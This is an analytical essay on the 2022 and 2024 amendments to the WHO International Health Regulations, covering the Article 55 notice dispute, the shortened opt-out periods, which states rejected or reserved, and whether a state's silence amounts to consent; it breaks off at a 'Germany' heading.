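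The 2024 Assembly was to open on 27 May, so the four-month deadline fell on 27 January. In its paper on how the group would work, the WHO promised a package for that Assembly "in accordance with Article 55". Under its terms of reference, the group was to deliver the final package in January, for the Director-General to send to states under the four-month rule. In October 2023 the co-chairs thought the group was unlikely to meet that deadline, and the members agreed to carry on until May. According to the Third World Network's *The Road to IHR Reform* (2026), the group's mandate ran out before the Assembly began, and a drafting group completed the text during the session. States therefore cannot have received the final text four months before the Assembly.

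Müller, a law lecturer at University College Dublin, and Behrendt, who founded the Global Health Responsibility Agency, argue that this broke Article 55. They reason that because amendments bind states without signature or ratification, the rule protects governments by giving them four months with a finished text to work out what it would cost and which laws it would change. In their view, 308 proposals that contradicted one another could not serve that purpose. They also argue that the WHO never meant its November 2022 mailing as a communication under Article 55, and sent the proposals only because the working group had asked for them.

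The WHO replied on 17 April 2024 that it had met the requirement many times over by circulating every proposal in November 2022. It counted 17 months between then and the Assembly, though the interval was just over 18. Finch and colleagues had made a fuller case in March. They pointed out that the rule covers "proposed" amendments, that states normally negotiate international texts until they are adopted, and that every party sat in the working group and received the results of each meeting. They also cited the 2005 Regulations, which negotiators finished at four in the morning on the Saturday before that year's Assembly.

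The wording favours the WHO. If the Director-General had to circulate the final text, the Assembly could only accept or refuse that text, and even one change agreed on the floor would have to wait a year. In 2022, however, the Assembly received a broad American package with proper notice and adopted only the part about time limits.

But without an outer limit, the WHO's reading leaves very little of the rule, because the Director-General could circulate a vague proposal on a subject and the Assembly could adopt almost anything on the same subject 18 months later. American administrative law handles a similar problem by letting an agency change a draft regulation after public comment only if the final version is a "logical outgrowth" of the draft. Most of the 2024 package would probably pass such a test. The new implementation committee, for example, was a compromise between three of the proposals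 from 2022. The "pandemic emergency" is a harder case, because the new alert level that Finch and colleagues describe among the proposals would have ranked below an international emergency, while the adopted level ranks above one.

The 2005 precedent shows how diplomats like to work, but it cannot show that working that way complies with Article 55. That year the Assembly adopted a whole new set of Regulations, and the four-month rule at issue is part of the text it adopted.

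The critics' point about the mailing has some support. In 2022 the WHO labelled its letter on the American text, *Proposal for amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022), a "formal communication" under Article 55. When it put the later proposals online in *Proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023), it cited a decision of the working group instead. But Article 55 does not prescribe any particular wording, and the Assembly had told the Director-General to communicate the proposals to all parties without delay, so the mailing was not done only for the working group. If states had the text, the missing label seems a poor reason to call the adoption unlawful.

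The critics' best evidence is the working group's own instructions, which show that in 2022 governments expected the four-month rule to apply to the finished package. Slovakia still thought so in November 2023, when it complained to the WHO that the group was seeking an exemption from the rule. But the same governments agreed to the later date, and the Assembly then adopted the package by consensus, expressly under Article 55. A party that waives a protection is in a weak position to complain about losing it. Müller and Behrendt reply that the Regulations do not allow any departure from the four months. Their objection has some merit, because the rule also protected members of parliament at home, who had not followed every draft as the delegates had.

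Those outsiders lost the chance to study a final text before their government joined the consensus in Geneva, so they could not tell its delegates how to vote on it. They still had more than 13 months afterwards to press for a rejection, which would have kept their country out of the amendments whether or not the adoption was lawful.

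## What did the 2022 amendment change, and why?

Resolution WHA75.12, which the Assembly adopted on 28 May 2022, gives states 10 months instead of 18 to reject an amendment to the Regulations or make a reservation to it. Amendments take effect after 12 months instead of 24. When a state makes a reservation to an amendment, the other parties have three months instead of six to object.

The shorter periods apply only to amendments. If the World Health Assembly replaced the Regulations, as it did in 2005, states would still have 18 months to refuse the new text and 24 months before it bound them. But the Assembly's resolution sets no limit on how much an amendment can change, so negotiators who want the shorter periods can keep the existing Regulations and rewrite large parts of them. The Assembly adopted the 2024 package, which changed 30 of the 66 articles, as an amendment.

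### One piece of an American package

The change began as the last item in a much longer American proposal. In January 2022 the United States asked the Assembly to amend 13 articles, mostly to make governments report outbreaks sooner and in more detail. The text the WHO circulated would have given a government 48 hours to assess a suspicious event. If the government did not accept the WHO's offer of help within another 48 hours, its silence would have counted as refusal, and the WHO could then have told other governments what it knew. A new compliance committee, with six government experts from each WHO region, would have met three times a year to consider whether states were meeting their obligations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Proposals to Amend the International Health Regulations* (2022) traces the package partly to calls in Congress for better compliance.

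The United States wanted a decision in May 2022, and in February Health Policy Watch's *United States Fast Tracks World Health Assembly Proposal* (2022) described its plans to lead a quick round of informal talks. Governments met on 16 March, 5 April and 3 May. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022), by 6 May they had agreed to go ahead only with changes to Article 59, which sets the time limits, and the resulting technical changes to other articles. The Commission expected talks on the rest of the American proposals to continue, perhaps concluding in time for the 2023 Assembly. The same week, Third World Network (2022) complained that the official working group was seeking endorsement of the American proposals in its draft report, which barely reflected members' comments.

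During the Assembly, Chakamba (2022) reported in *US seeks progress on International Health Regulations amendments* that Loyce Pace, the assistant secretary for global affairs at the US health department, thought the United States could at least win one part of its package and would look bad if it went home with nothing.

The timing clauses were probably easier to agree on because they did not oblige any state to report an outbreak or admit a foreign team. They set how quickly later amendments would bind states, and in May 2022 nobody knew what those amendments would contain.

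### How the numbers moved

The United States first asked for much shorter periods than it got. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/830* (2022), in which EU governments set their common position on 20 May, gives the periods under discussion just before the Assembly opened.

| Period, in months | Before the change | US proposal, January 2022 | EU position, 20 May | Adopted, 28 May |
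|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reject an amendment or make a reservation | 18 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| From notification to entry into force | 24 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| For others to object to a reservation | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra time to adjust domestic law | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| From notification to the last date for adjusting domestic law | 36 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

Under the January proposal, an amendment would have taken effect on the day the period for refusing it ended. By May, every period was exactly half its old length: nine months instead of 18 to refuse an amendment or enter a reservation, three instead of six to settle a reservation, and 12 instead of 24 for the amendment to take effect. Negotiators seem to have simply halved the existing timetable, which meant that a reservation arriving on the last day could still be settled by the time the amendment took effect, as under the old rules.

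Two of the figures changed again during the Assembly. *Assembly Approves Process to Update International Health Regulations on Pandemic Response* (Fletcher, 2022) reports that, according to Colin McIff, another US health official, states would have 10 months rather than nine to refuse an amendment, and 12 months rather than six to bring their laws into line after it took effect. The second concession gave back adjustment time that states had under the old rules and that the draft would have taken from them. It is separate from the 12-month period before an amendment enters into force, which negotiators had already settled on by early May.

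The extra month for refusing did not delay amendments, which still take effect after 12 months. Instead, it shortened the interval between the last day to refuse and entry into force from three months to two. Governments got one more month to decide but one less to prepare once the decision was final. The shorter interval also meant that a reservation made near the deadline would still be pending when the amendment took effect for other countries, as happened to Switzerland in 2025.

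### What the sponsors and the doubters got

The WHO draft of 27 May lists as sponsors the United States, the European Union and its member states, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Colombia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Monaco. No African government was among them. Fletcher reported that the African Group, which negotiates for the WHO's African members, had resisted the resolution earlier in the week because it feared that changes to the Regulations might be adopted without enough study or input.

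The Assembly did most to overcome that resistance through a separate decision on the Tuesday, which opened a two-year process in which any state could propose its own amendments by 30 September 2022. The sponsors also added a paragraph urging states to help one another build public health capacity. They replaced a preamble sentence noting a consensus on shortening the periods with one that mentioned equity among the issues for later amendments. The committee adopted the revised text by consensus on the Friday, and the full Assembly followed on the Saturday.

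So the sponsors got a faster procedure, and the doubters got a chance to make their own proposals, which the faster procedure would also speed up. According to Third World Network, the proposals that followed from richer countries mostly concerned information-sharing, while those from developing countries mostly concerned equity, especially access to health products.

US officials argued that targeted changes to the Regulations could take effect within three years, whereas a pandemic treaty would take far longer to negotiate and ratify. Reuters' *First steps in reforming global health emergency rules adopted at WHO meeting* (2022) quoted Sheba Crocker, the US ambassador in Geneva, who said that modernised Regulations would help all countries and provide the information and transparency needed in future crises. Her argument was for the substantive amendments still to come, since the 2022 change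 affected only their timing.

The European Union similarly argued that shorter periods would let states adapt the Regulations to "changing needs" more rapidly. The European Commission called the change "procedural in nature", a description with practical use because EU law lets the Council, where the member governments sit, quickly fix a common position on decisions by an international body unless they alter the institutional framework of the agreement. The Commission judged that this decision did not alter that framework.

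That is defensible, because the change gave the WHO no new power and left every state its right to refuse. But much of that right's value depends on how long a state has to use it, and EU governments seem to have recognized this. The Commission's draft let the Commission agree to any adjustment in Geneva that did not endanger the aim of the amendment. The Council of the European Union added the condition that adjustments must not shorten the general periods further.

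### Two years to take effect

The 2022 amendment was itself subject to the longer periods it replaced. The Director-General notified states of it on 31 May 2022, they had until 1 December 2023 to reject it, and the shorter periods came into force on 31 May 2024. The Assembly adopted the 2024 amendments the next day.

The one-day margin probably did not matter, because the periods run from the notification, which for the 2024 package came only in September. The two-year wait mattered more. Supporters justified the change by the urgency of the pandemic, but it could not speed up anything until two years later. If the rest of the American proposals had been ready for the 2023 Assembly, as the European Commission thought possible, the old periods would have applied to them.

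A state that said nothing during the 18 months allowed for objecting to the 2022 amendment has eight fewer months to object to any later amendment. The Assembly could shorten the period again in the same way, even to the three months it allowed for some early amendments.

Canada formally accepted the amendment, although silence would have been enough to bind it. The Canadian reprint of the World Health Assembly resolution dates the acceptance to 24 May 2024, almost 24 months after the notification and a week before entry into force. Canada may have had no reason to hurry, because the deadline for refusing had passed in December 2023 and its acceptance no longer changed anything. But if a government takes that long over a change to five procedural articles, ten months is not much time to consider a large package.

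### Four rejections

Four of the 196 parties rejected the amendment.

- **Iran** did so on 12 July 2023 and gave no reason.
- **The Netherlands** wrote on 16 August 2023 that it would not meet its constitutional requirements before the December deadline. It promised to withdraw the rejection once it had.
- **New Zealand** wrote on 29 November 2023, two days before the deadline, that its government needed further time to consider the amendment.
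- **Slovakia** wrote on 30 November 2023 that it did not want less time to examine the amendments then under negotiation. Its health minister thought that some of the proposals, if adopted as submitted, would conflict with the country's constitutional order and sovereignty.

Of the states that rejected the amendment, only Slovakia objected to the shorter periods themselves. It rejected the amendment within its 18-month window so that it would also have 18 months to consider future amendments. The Netherlands and New Zealand stated no objection to the content. They rejected the amendment because they would otherwise have been bound by it before they had finished deciding whether to accept it.

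Two of the four, the Netherlands and Slovakia, had also sponsored the draft resolution, which was submitted in the name of the European Union "and its Member States". The Dutch government supported the text in Geneva before it was able to accept it at home. Slovakia's new government mentioned in its letter that it had taken office in the meantime. A consensus at the Assembly is therefore weak evidence that each government behind it will accept the result.

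These four states kept the longer periods, so they had until March 2026 to refuse the 2024 amendments. Rejecting the 2022 amendment had no obvious drawback, and any other government could have kept the longer periods in the same way, so it is hard to say that anyone imposed the change on an unwilling state. It is also hard to say how many of the other 192 states wanted it, since their silence could equally mean approval, indifference or failure to read the notice.

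### Was it worth losing eight months?

The argument for the change is that faults exposed by a crisis should be fixed quickly. In 2021 an independent panel concluded that the Regulations badly needed updating to speed up information-sharing. Fletcher gives the example of a polio outbreak in Malawi, where months passed before a report on it came out. Under the old periods, even an adopted amendment to fix such delays would have taken two more years to enter into force.

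About 40 months passed between the Assembly of May 2022, which opened the wider negotiations, and September 2025, when the resulting amendments took effect. Negotiation took 24 months, preparing the notification took almost four, and the waiting period took 12. With the old 24-month waiting period, the total would have been 52 months, so the 2022 change cut it by a little under a quarter for about 180 states.

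How much that year matters depends on the rule being amended. A government that likes an amendment can usually follow it from the day of the vote, so the shorter period mainly affects governments that would otherwise wait. It matters a great deal for reporting duties, because every country depends on reports from the country where an outbreak starts. It matters less for a duty such as setting up a national authority, which a government can do whenever it likes and for which it may claim another 12 months.

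The case against the change is that many governments need a vote in parliament before they can agree to new obligations, and ten months is often too short for one. The American side knew of the problem. A senior US official told Fletcher that the issues raised difficulties for legislatures as well as governments and needed due consideration. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments, most of them because they had not completed their domestic procedures. This casts doubt on the shorter period, because a deadline that falls before parliaments can vote pushes willing governments into refusing.

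The old 18-month deadline would have prevented some, but not all, of these rejections. The Netherlands still had 18 months and rejected the 2024 package anyway. The longer period would have helped only the countries whose parliaments could finish between July 2025 and March 2026. A provisional rejection also does limited harm, since the government can withdraw it.

The six-month period the United States originally proposed would have been much worse on this count. It would have started with the September 2024 notification and ended in March 2025. The United States rejected the package that July, under a new administration, two days before the ten-month period ended.

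Ten months seems too short for governments that need a parliamentary vote, and even eighteen was evidently not enough for some of them. Faster notification could have saved some of the time with less loss of scrutiny. If work on the language versions had not delayed the 2024 notification, the amendments could have taken effect up to three and a half months sooner, and every parliament would still have had its full ten months.

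## Who has rejected amendments, and for what reasons?

A government that wants to reject an amendment, make a reservation or claim extra time has to write to the Director-General, and the WHO reprints the letters alongside the Regulations. Most are a few paragraphs long, and some give no reason. Readers can still use them to count which governments refused what, and to check whether a government that called its refusal temporary later withdrew it.

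### Before 2024

No state rejected the 2005 Regulations, although they changed far more than any amendment since. India and the United States made the only reservations. India kept the right to treat a whole country as infected with yellow fever as soon as that country reported the disease, and its letter cited the reservations it held under the 1969 rules. The European Union told the WHO that it expected India to apply the reservation reasonably, because an outbreak in a distant territory such as French Guiana could otherwise disrupt travel and trade from most of the EU.

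Besides its reservation about federalism, the United States recorded three "understandings", which set out how it read the text. Under one, it need not report a health risk abroad if doing so would hamper its armed forces. Iran objected to both this understanding and the reservation. Tonga was the only state to claim extra time, which it needed to review its Public Health Act and improve checks at one airport and one seaport.

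No state rejected the 2014 amendment, which made yellow fever certificates valid for life. Four rejected the 2022 amendment on time limits.

### Eleven rejections by July 2025

Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the 2024 amendments before the main deadline of 19 July 2025.

| State | WHO received the letter | Reason in the letter | On withdrawing the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February | parliament has not finished | will withdraw once it has |
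| Israel | 4 July | "current circumstances" | keeps the right to |
| Canada | 8 July | internal treaty process unfinished | will report when it is complete |
| Czech Republic | 14 July | constitutional requirements not met in time | "may" withdraw |
| Germany | 14 July | legislation still in progress | will withdraw |
| Philippines | 15 July | domestic requirements not met | will withdraw |
| Austria | 17 July | parliament has not approved | will withdraw |
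| United States | 17 July | none | nothing |
| Argentina | 18 July | legal, institutional and budgetary review | nothing |
| Italy | 18 July | none | nothing |
| Brazil | 19 July | Congress has not approved | intends to withdraw |

Apart from the Netherlands, all of them wrote in the last 16 days of a ten-month period.

Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines rejected the amendments because they had not finished approving them domestically. Several of these governments wanted the amendments. The Philippines welcomed them in the same letter in which it rejected them, and Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to refuse. Brazil's executive was treating the new text as a recommendation until Congress voted and had already begun adjusting its procedures to it.

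The Czech letter is the most guarded of the seven. It follows the Dutch letter of August 2023 on the earlier amendment almost word for word, and even calls the Czech mission a "Permanent Representation", which is the Dutch term. But the Czechs wrote that they "may" withdraw their rejection instead of "will", which looks like a deliberate change.

Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States did not mention unfinished approval. Israel was at war in Gaza in July 2025, so its "current circumstances" could have meant that the government had no time for the matter, or could have been a polite refusal. Opposition is more likely, because in October 2026 Israel voted against a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics that welcomed the WHO's Pandemic Agreement.

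The United States gave its reasons in public rather than in its letter. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025), a press release from the US health department, claims that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This is wrong because the Director-General can only issue non-binding recommendations. *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'* (Cullinan, 2025) reports that Tedros corrected the claim within days and added that the United States had helped negotiate the text and joined the consensus on it. He also accepted that member states have the right to decide whether to adopt amendments.

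Other American complaints matched the text more closely. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, objected that the amendments promote the WHO's role in making access to health products fairer. The amendments do that, and they give the WHO most of the new work on access. Whether this is a fault is a political judgement, on which the Trump administration disagreed with the Biden administration, whose delegation was a vice-chair of the negotiating group.

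Italy's reason became public 14 months after its letter. On 25 September 2026, its representative told a UN meeting that Italy supported neither the Pandemic Agreement nor the 2024 amendments, according to Interest of Justice's newsletter *Italy says the WHO is overstepping its mandate*. The newsletter, citing a Health Policy Watch report, says Italy objected that the WHO was exceeding its constitutional mandate and cutting into national sovereignty. Interest of Justice is a campaign group that sued in 2024 to invalidate the amendments, so it had a motive to publicise the statement. But the account fits Italy's conduct. The EU had invited its members in May 2025 to accept the amendments, and Italy rejected them without claiming that it needed more time.

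### One withdrawal and three more rejections

Germany withdrew its rejection on 23 February 2026, as it had promised, and the amendments bound it from the same day, according to the WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2026), a letter that the Director-General sent to all parties on 1 May. The rejection had therefore kept Germany under the old text for about five months longer than most of the world.

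The same letter shows that, among the states with the longer deadline of March 2026, Iran rejected the amendments on 12 March, and New Zealand and Slovakia did so on 16 March. The Netherlands had already rejected them, so all four states that kept the old 18-month period refused the amendments. These states had kept that period by rejecting the 2022 amendment and were already more hesitant than most, so their record is poor evidence of how other states would have responded to an 18-month deadline. The WHO had said the amendments would bind these four states from 19 September 2026, but none of them was bound on that date.

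New Zealand gave no reason in its note and said it might later withdraw the rejection. Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform* approvingly quotes a post by the foreign minister, Winston Peters, who wrote that decisions about New Zealanders' health should come "from Wellington, not Geneva", and that his party had promised to have the amendments rejected. In 2023 New Zealand had rejected the earlier amendment because it needed more time to consider it. After that extra time, the government's request for delay became a refusal on principle, although Peters spoke for a small coalition party and his argument didn't appear in the note.

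Slovakia's rejection was no surprise, since it had already spoken against the package at the Assembly.

There were 13 rejections on 1 May 2026, made up of the earlier eleven without Germany's, plus three from March. Six of the 13 are provisional, namely those of Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the Philippines.

Canada may have since withdrawn its rejection. Rebel News' *Canada's governor general quietly locks the country into the WHO's expanded pandemic powers* reports that the governor general authorised the foreign minister in May 2026 to accept the amendments. Rebel News is a partisan outlet that opposes the WHO, but it reports a formal act, an Order in Council, and says that Parliament did not vote. The authorisation doesn't itself withdraw the rejection, but if Canada has since notified the WHO, 12 rejections remain. The authorisation needed no parliamentary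 vote but still came about 20 months after the WHO's notification of the amendments, so slow parliaments cannot be the whole explanation for missed deadlines.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), dated 20 July, still names Austria, the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and Slovakia as having rejected the amendments. Brazil and the Philippines do not appear to have withdrawn their rejections either, so the number of states still rejecting the amendments in December 2026 is probably 12 or 13.

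Of the seven governments that gave unfinished procedures as their reason, one has withdrawn its rejection and another has at least approved the amendments. A provisional rejection can last for years without anyone in government opposing the rule. The Netherlands promised in August 2023 to withdraw its rejection of the 2022 amendment, but the Commission still listed that rejection almost three years later.

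### Reservations and extra time

Two parties accepted the 2024 amendments with reservations. Switzerland reserved its position on two clauses that make addressing misinformation and disinformation part of the risk communication each state must be able to carry out. It wrote that it would continue to inform the public based on evidence and with strict regard for freedom of expression, the media and science.

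Kennedy raised the same concern when he said that the amendments opened the door to propaganda and censorship. Switzerland dealt with it by reserving two clauses and accepting the other changes, so a government that worried only about censorship did not need to reject all the amendments. The United States had wider objections and was already leaving the WHO, so a reservation would not have satisfied it.

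The Holy See is not a member of the WHO and made two reservations because of this. It will decide case by case whether to follow the new financial mechanism, which is accountable to an Assembly where the Holy See has no vote. It also will not let the Assembly settle its disputes with the WHO over the amendments. Separately, it declared that terms such as "health services" do not include abortion or contraception.

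Both sets of reservations stood because too few states objected. Bringing a reservation before the Assembly would have required about 65 objections. The last states able to object had until 8 February 2026, and the WHO received nothing from them.

Eight states accepted the amendments but claimed up to a further year to change their laws: Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa. Latvia said it still had to choose a national authority for the Regulations and then revise an epidemiological law and two sets of government rules. Its emergency medical service would act as the authority in the meantime. Hungary partly blamed the EU, whose invitation to accept came only on 26 May 2025, less than eight weeks before the deadline.

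Hungary, Latvia, Germany and the Czech Republic all cited slow legislative processes, but Hungary and Latvia accepted the amendments while Germany and the Czech Republic rejected them. The difference seems to be whether parliament must approve the international commitment itself or only the resulting changes to domestic law. A government that needs approval only for the domestic changes can accept the amendments first and legislate afterwards.

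States that rejected the amendments did not always have to comply later than those that accepted them. Germany, which had rejected them, was bound in February 2026, while France had an extra year, until 19 September, to put its legal and administrative arrangements in place. That year has now ended for all eight states that had it.

### What does the silence of the others mean?

Thirteen of the 197 parties, about 7%, submitted rejections. The letters do not justify counting the other 93% as approval, as a supporter of opt-out rules might.

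Of the 196 parties at the deadline, 14 have rejected the amendments at some point, two made reservations and eight claimed extra time. Six more wrote to accept the amendments or to say that they would implement them: Algeria, China, Eswatini, Namibia, Portugal and Türkiye. The other 166, about 85% of the parties, sent nothing to show whether they accepted the amendments. They include Greece, which wrote only to dispute Türkiye's account of the shipping rules in the Turkish straits.

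There is some evidence that governments that stay silent may approve of the amendments. Apart from Türkiye's, all the letters of acceptance reached the WHO after 19 July 2025, when the deadline for refusing had passed and the letters no longer had any effect. Without those letters, the five governments that sent them would be indistinguishable from the 166 that sent nothing. Namibia had held national consultations before it replied, and had comments on access to health products. It was probably not the only government to have read the text without responding before the deadline. At least five of the 35 states that spoke in favour at the 2024 Assembly must also be among the 166, since only 30 states took any position in writing.

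However, governments that approved the amendments had not always read them closely. Algeria wrote that it fully supported the amendments and praised several, including an early warning stage before the declaration of an international emergency. The adopted text has no such stage; negotiators had discussed an "early action alert" of that kind but dropped it. The Algerian health ministry may have worked partly from an older draft. If a ministry that wrote in support of the amendments could make that mistake, other governments may have let the deadline pass with only a vague idea of what they were accepting.

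The evidence on neglect and lack of capacity is indirect. Thirteen of the 27 EU members rejected the amendments or claimed extra time, while 11 of the other 169 parties rejected them, made a reservation or claimed extra time. None of those 11 is among the world's poorest countries, and South Africa is the only African state among them.

This pattern is what one would expect if replying takes lawyers and officials that poorer health ministries lack. Another possible explanation is that African governments had less reason to object, because they had pushed for the provisions on fair access to health products and the new implementation committee largely follows a model they proposed. The EU's members, meanwhile, had a recent decision from Brussels reminding them to act. The pattern fits both explanations, and the letters don't show which is right.

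Portugal comes closest to a documented procedural mistake. On 24 July 2025, five days late, it wrote that it was revising its laws and might miss the September date because of parliamentary procedure. Article 59 offers extra time for exactly this situation, but the WHO filed the letter as a general statement, not as a claim for the extra year.

The number of governments that stayed silent and have since set up a National IHR Authority, the coordinating body the amendments require, would be better evidence than any of this. A state that approved of the amendments, or at least noticed them, should have one by now.

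### Three versions of the same Regulations

The parties to the Regulations now fall under three different texts.

| Text that applies | Parties | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 text with the 2014 change | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia | 4 |
| The same, with the 2022 time limits | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States | 9 |
| The same, with the 2024 amendments as well | all others, with reservations by Switzerland and the Holy See | 184 |

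If Canada has withdrawn its rejection, the last two numbers become 8 and 185. The old reservations by India and the United States still apply, whichever text governs those countries.

Often this will make little difference. The rejecting states have not accepted the new "pandemic emergency" level of alert, but a pandemic emergency is an international emergency that meets some further conditions. If the Director-General declared one, it would still count as an international emergency under the older texts, and the Director-General could issue the same kind of non-binding advice. The benefits of some of the WHO's new duties also cannot be withheld from the rejecting states. For example, once the WHO publishes an assessment of which vaccines are available, rejecting states such as Italy can read it too.

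Differences between the texts cause more difficulty for documents used across borders. The 2024 amendments provide for digital health certificates and ways to verify them. A traveller from a country under the new text could show a digital yellow fever certificate in a country under an older one, where the rules are written for paper certificates with a clinician's signature and an official stamp. Officials there may well accept it, but the older text doesn't oblige them to.

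The hardest case is the States Parties Committee, a new body meant to help governments carry out the Regulations. Article 54 bis, added by the 2024 amendments, opens it to all states parties. Austria has rejected that article but is still a state party, so on a plain reading it has a seat. The committee must adopt its rules by consensus, so if the rejecting states take part, any one of them could block the rules of a body it has refused to accept. If they do not take part, about a dozen governments have no say in a committee whose work includes the older articles that still bind them.

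The committee's first meeting was due to run from 31 August to 2 September 2026. In its July proposal, the European Commission wanted the member states "that are represented" in the committee to present the EU's position, but it did not say whether these would include the five that had rejected the amendments. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, an article for Third World Network about the committee's draft rules, point out that the draft would fill an advisory subcommittee with experts from existing WHO lists, which may include people from states that are not party to the amended text. An American or Italian expert could advise on rules that their own government has rejected. This matters less than who sits on the committee itself, because the experts would not represent governments.

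The new financial mechanism raises a similar problem. It is supposed to coordinate funding for poorer countries' health systems, and it answers to the World Health Assembly, where every WHO member votes. Brazil can therefore vote on how to run a mechanism that its own Congress has not accepted. The rejecting states are few, but they include some of the richest. Four of the G7 countries (Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States) rejected the amendments, and only Germany is certain to have reversed its rejection. Because the amendments set no amount that any state must pay, the mechanism depends on willing donors, and the rejections could cost it more than their number suggests.

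The Pandemic Agreement would create another complication for countries that rejected the 2024 amendments if it entered into force. It has no procedure of its own for declaring an emergency and relies on the Director-General's decision under the Regulations. A country that joined the Agreement before withdrawing its rejection would take on duties triggered by a pandemic emergency, a category that does not exist in the version of the Regulations that binds it.

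### Do the United States and Argentina still count?

Both countries rejected the amendments in July 2025 while they were withdrawing from the WHO. The US health department explained that the amendments would become binding if the government did not reject them by 19 July, "regardless of the United States' withdrawal from the WHO". The United States remained a member until January 2026, so the department may have meant only the four months between the amendments' entry into force and the country's departure. It may also have believed that the Regulations continue to bind a state after it leaves.

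The US government now says that the Regulations do not bind it at all, although it is uncertain whether leaving the WHO is enough to withdraw from them.

Argentina's position is less clear. Barnett dates its departure from the WHO to March 2026, but in May the Assembly only took note of its letter. Barnett also writes that older versions of the Regulations still apply to all the rejecting states except the United States and Argentina, which assumes that leaving the WHO is enough to end their obligations. If that is right, 11 rejections remain among 195 parties, or 10 if Canada has withdrawn its own. If it is wrong, both countries must still report to the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak at home may be an international emergency, though neither government seems to think it has to follow the Regulations.

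## Is silence consent, and what part do national parliaments play?

In law, an amendment binds a silent state because the state agreed to that rule beforehand. WHO members accepted the opt-out clause, Article 22 of the WHO Constitution, when they joined, and each can still refuse any particular amendment. A government that lets the ten months pass leaves its right to refuse unused, and is bound by its original consent rather than by a new one.

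A government that accepted an amendment by staying silent will find it hard to escape the amendment later by pointing to its own constitution. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to carry out a treaty. Article 46 makes an exception for a state whose consent broke a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, but only if the breach was "manifest", meaning obvious to any other government acting normally and in good faith. If a health minister lets the deadline pass although the constitution required a vote in parliament, other governments see only that no objection has arrived. They would see the same thing if parliament had approved the amendment, so the breach would hardly be obvious to them.

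### How much did states agree to when they joined?

Consent to a procedure might cover only the kind of result that people expected from it. A tenant who agrees to follow the house rules as the landlord revises them has probably accepted a new rule about bicycles in the hallway, but not a higher rent. The WHO's founders had cholera and plague in mind in 1946, and nobody then could have foreseen all the duties that governments took on in 2025 by not objecting to the 2024 amendments, which deal with vaccine access, health financing and disinformation.

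Unlike a tenant, who cannot refuse a new rule and stay, a state can reject an amendment and remain a party to the Regulations. Amendments to the WHO Constitution bind even the members that voted against them, so the consent those members gave on joining is the only justification for binding them. Under the Regulations, the consent given on joining establishes only that a state must write to the WHO if it does not want to be bound by an amendment. That consent is sometimes recent. Palestine joined the Regulations in December 2025, three months after the 2024 amendments took effect.

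How far silence counts as consent depends on whether states can really use their right to refuse. Philosophers who write about tacit consent usually ask whether the silent person knew that a decision was pending, had time to think, and could object easily and without suffering for it. The Regulations meet these conditions fairly well for states. The Director-General writes to every party, a rejection needs no reasons, and a state that rejects an amendment keeps its seat and vote and stays under the older rules. The South Centre (2025), a Geneva think tank of developing countries, reads the procedure as letting a state reject "any or all" of the amendments. That would make silence about each article more meaningful, but nobody has tested this reading. The weak points are the time allowed and who inside the state knew.

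Some international lawyers think consent matters less than this discussion assumes. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, argues that international law is too committed to consent, because states that cause a problem can refuse to be bound by the rule that would solve it. Kumm (2016) thinks a state's claim to be left alone weakens where its conduct harms people elsewhere. On his approach, a duty to report outbreaks needs less consent than a duty to spend more on clinics at home, because hiding an outbreak can harm people in other countries.

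Opt-out amendments achieve little of what Guzman wants, because the government that most needs to be bound can still opt out by sending a letter. In that respect the procedure is much closer to ratification than to majority rule.

Insisting on ratification also carries the risk that governments will bypass formal law. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, studied competition law, climate change and terrorist financing to see whether states were giving up consent to solve shared problems. He found that formal international law had stayed largely consensual, but governments increasingly went around it through informal bodies and unilateral measures, in which consent counts for less and powerful states often dominate. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, also stress the concern about hierarchy among states. Another reply, *From Contract to Status*, borrows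 the Victorian jurist Henry Maine's idea that societies progress from fixed status to free contract. It treats treaties between formally equal states as the contracts of international law, and Krisch's evidence as a shift away from them.

If the realistic alternative to an opt-out is a club of rich countries rather than a ratified treaty, the opt-out protects weaker states better, because each has a vote in the Assembly and a right to refuse. But none of Krisch's three cases concerns health, and they cannot show what governments would have done in 2024 without an opt-out. The right to refuse is also less useful to a ministry that has no lawyer to review the Director-General's letter.

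### Who inside the state has to act?

An opt-out rule changes who has to act within a country as well as between countries. Under ratification, a government that wants a new rule has to formally accept it, and in many countries it has to win a vote first. Under the opt-out procedure, the same government can accept the rule by doing nothing, and its opponents have to get it to object in writing before the deadline.

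The Austrian Parliament's *Nie wieder Coronaregime* ("Never again a corona regime") records an urgent motion that the opposition member Gerhard Kaniak brought on 9 July 2025, ten days before the deadline. Kaniak wanted Austria to reject the amendments and complained that the government was taking on duties without a parliamentary debate. Parliament voted the motion down the same day (Austrian Parliament, 2025). The WHO still received Austria's rejection eight days later, because parliament had to approve the amendments and had not yet done so. If Austrian law had left the decision to the cabinet, silence would have bound the country that month, and parliament would have had no say beyond its vote on Kaniak's motion.

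#### Germany

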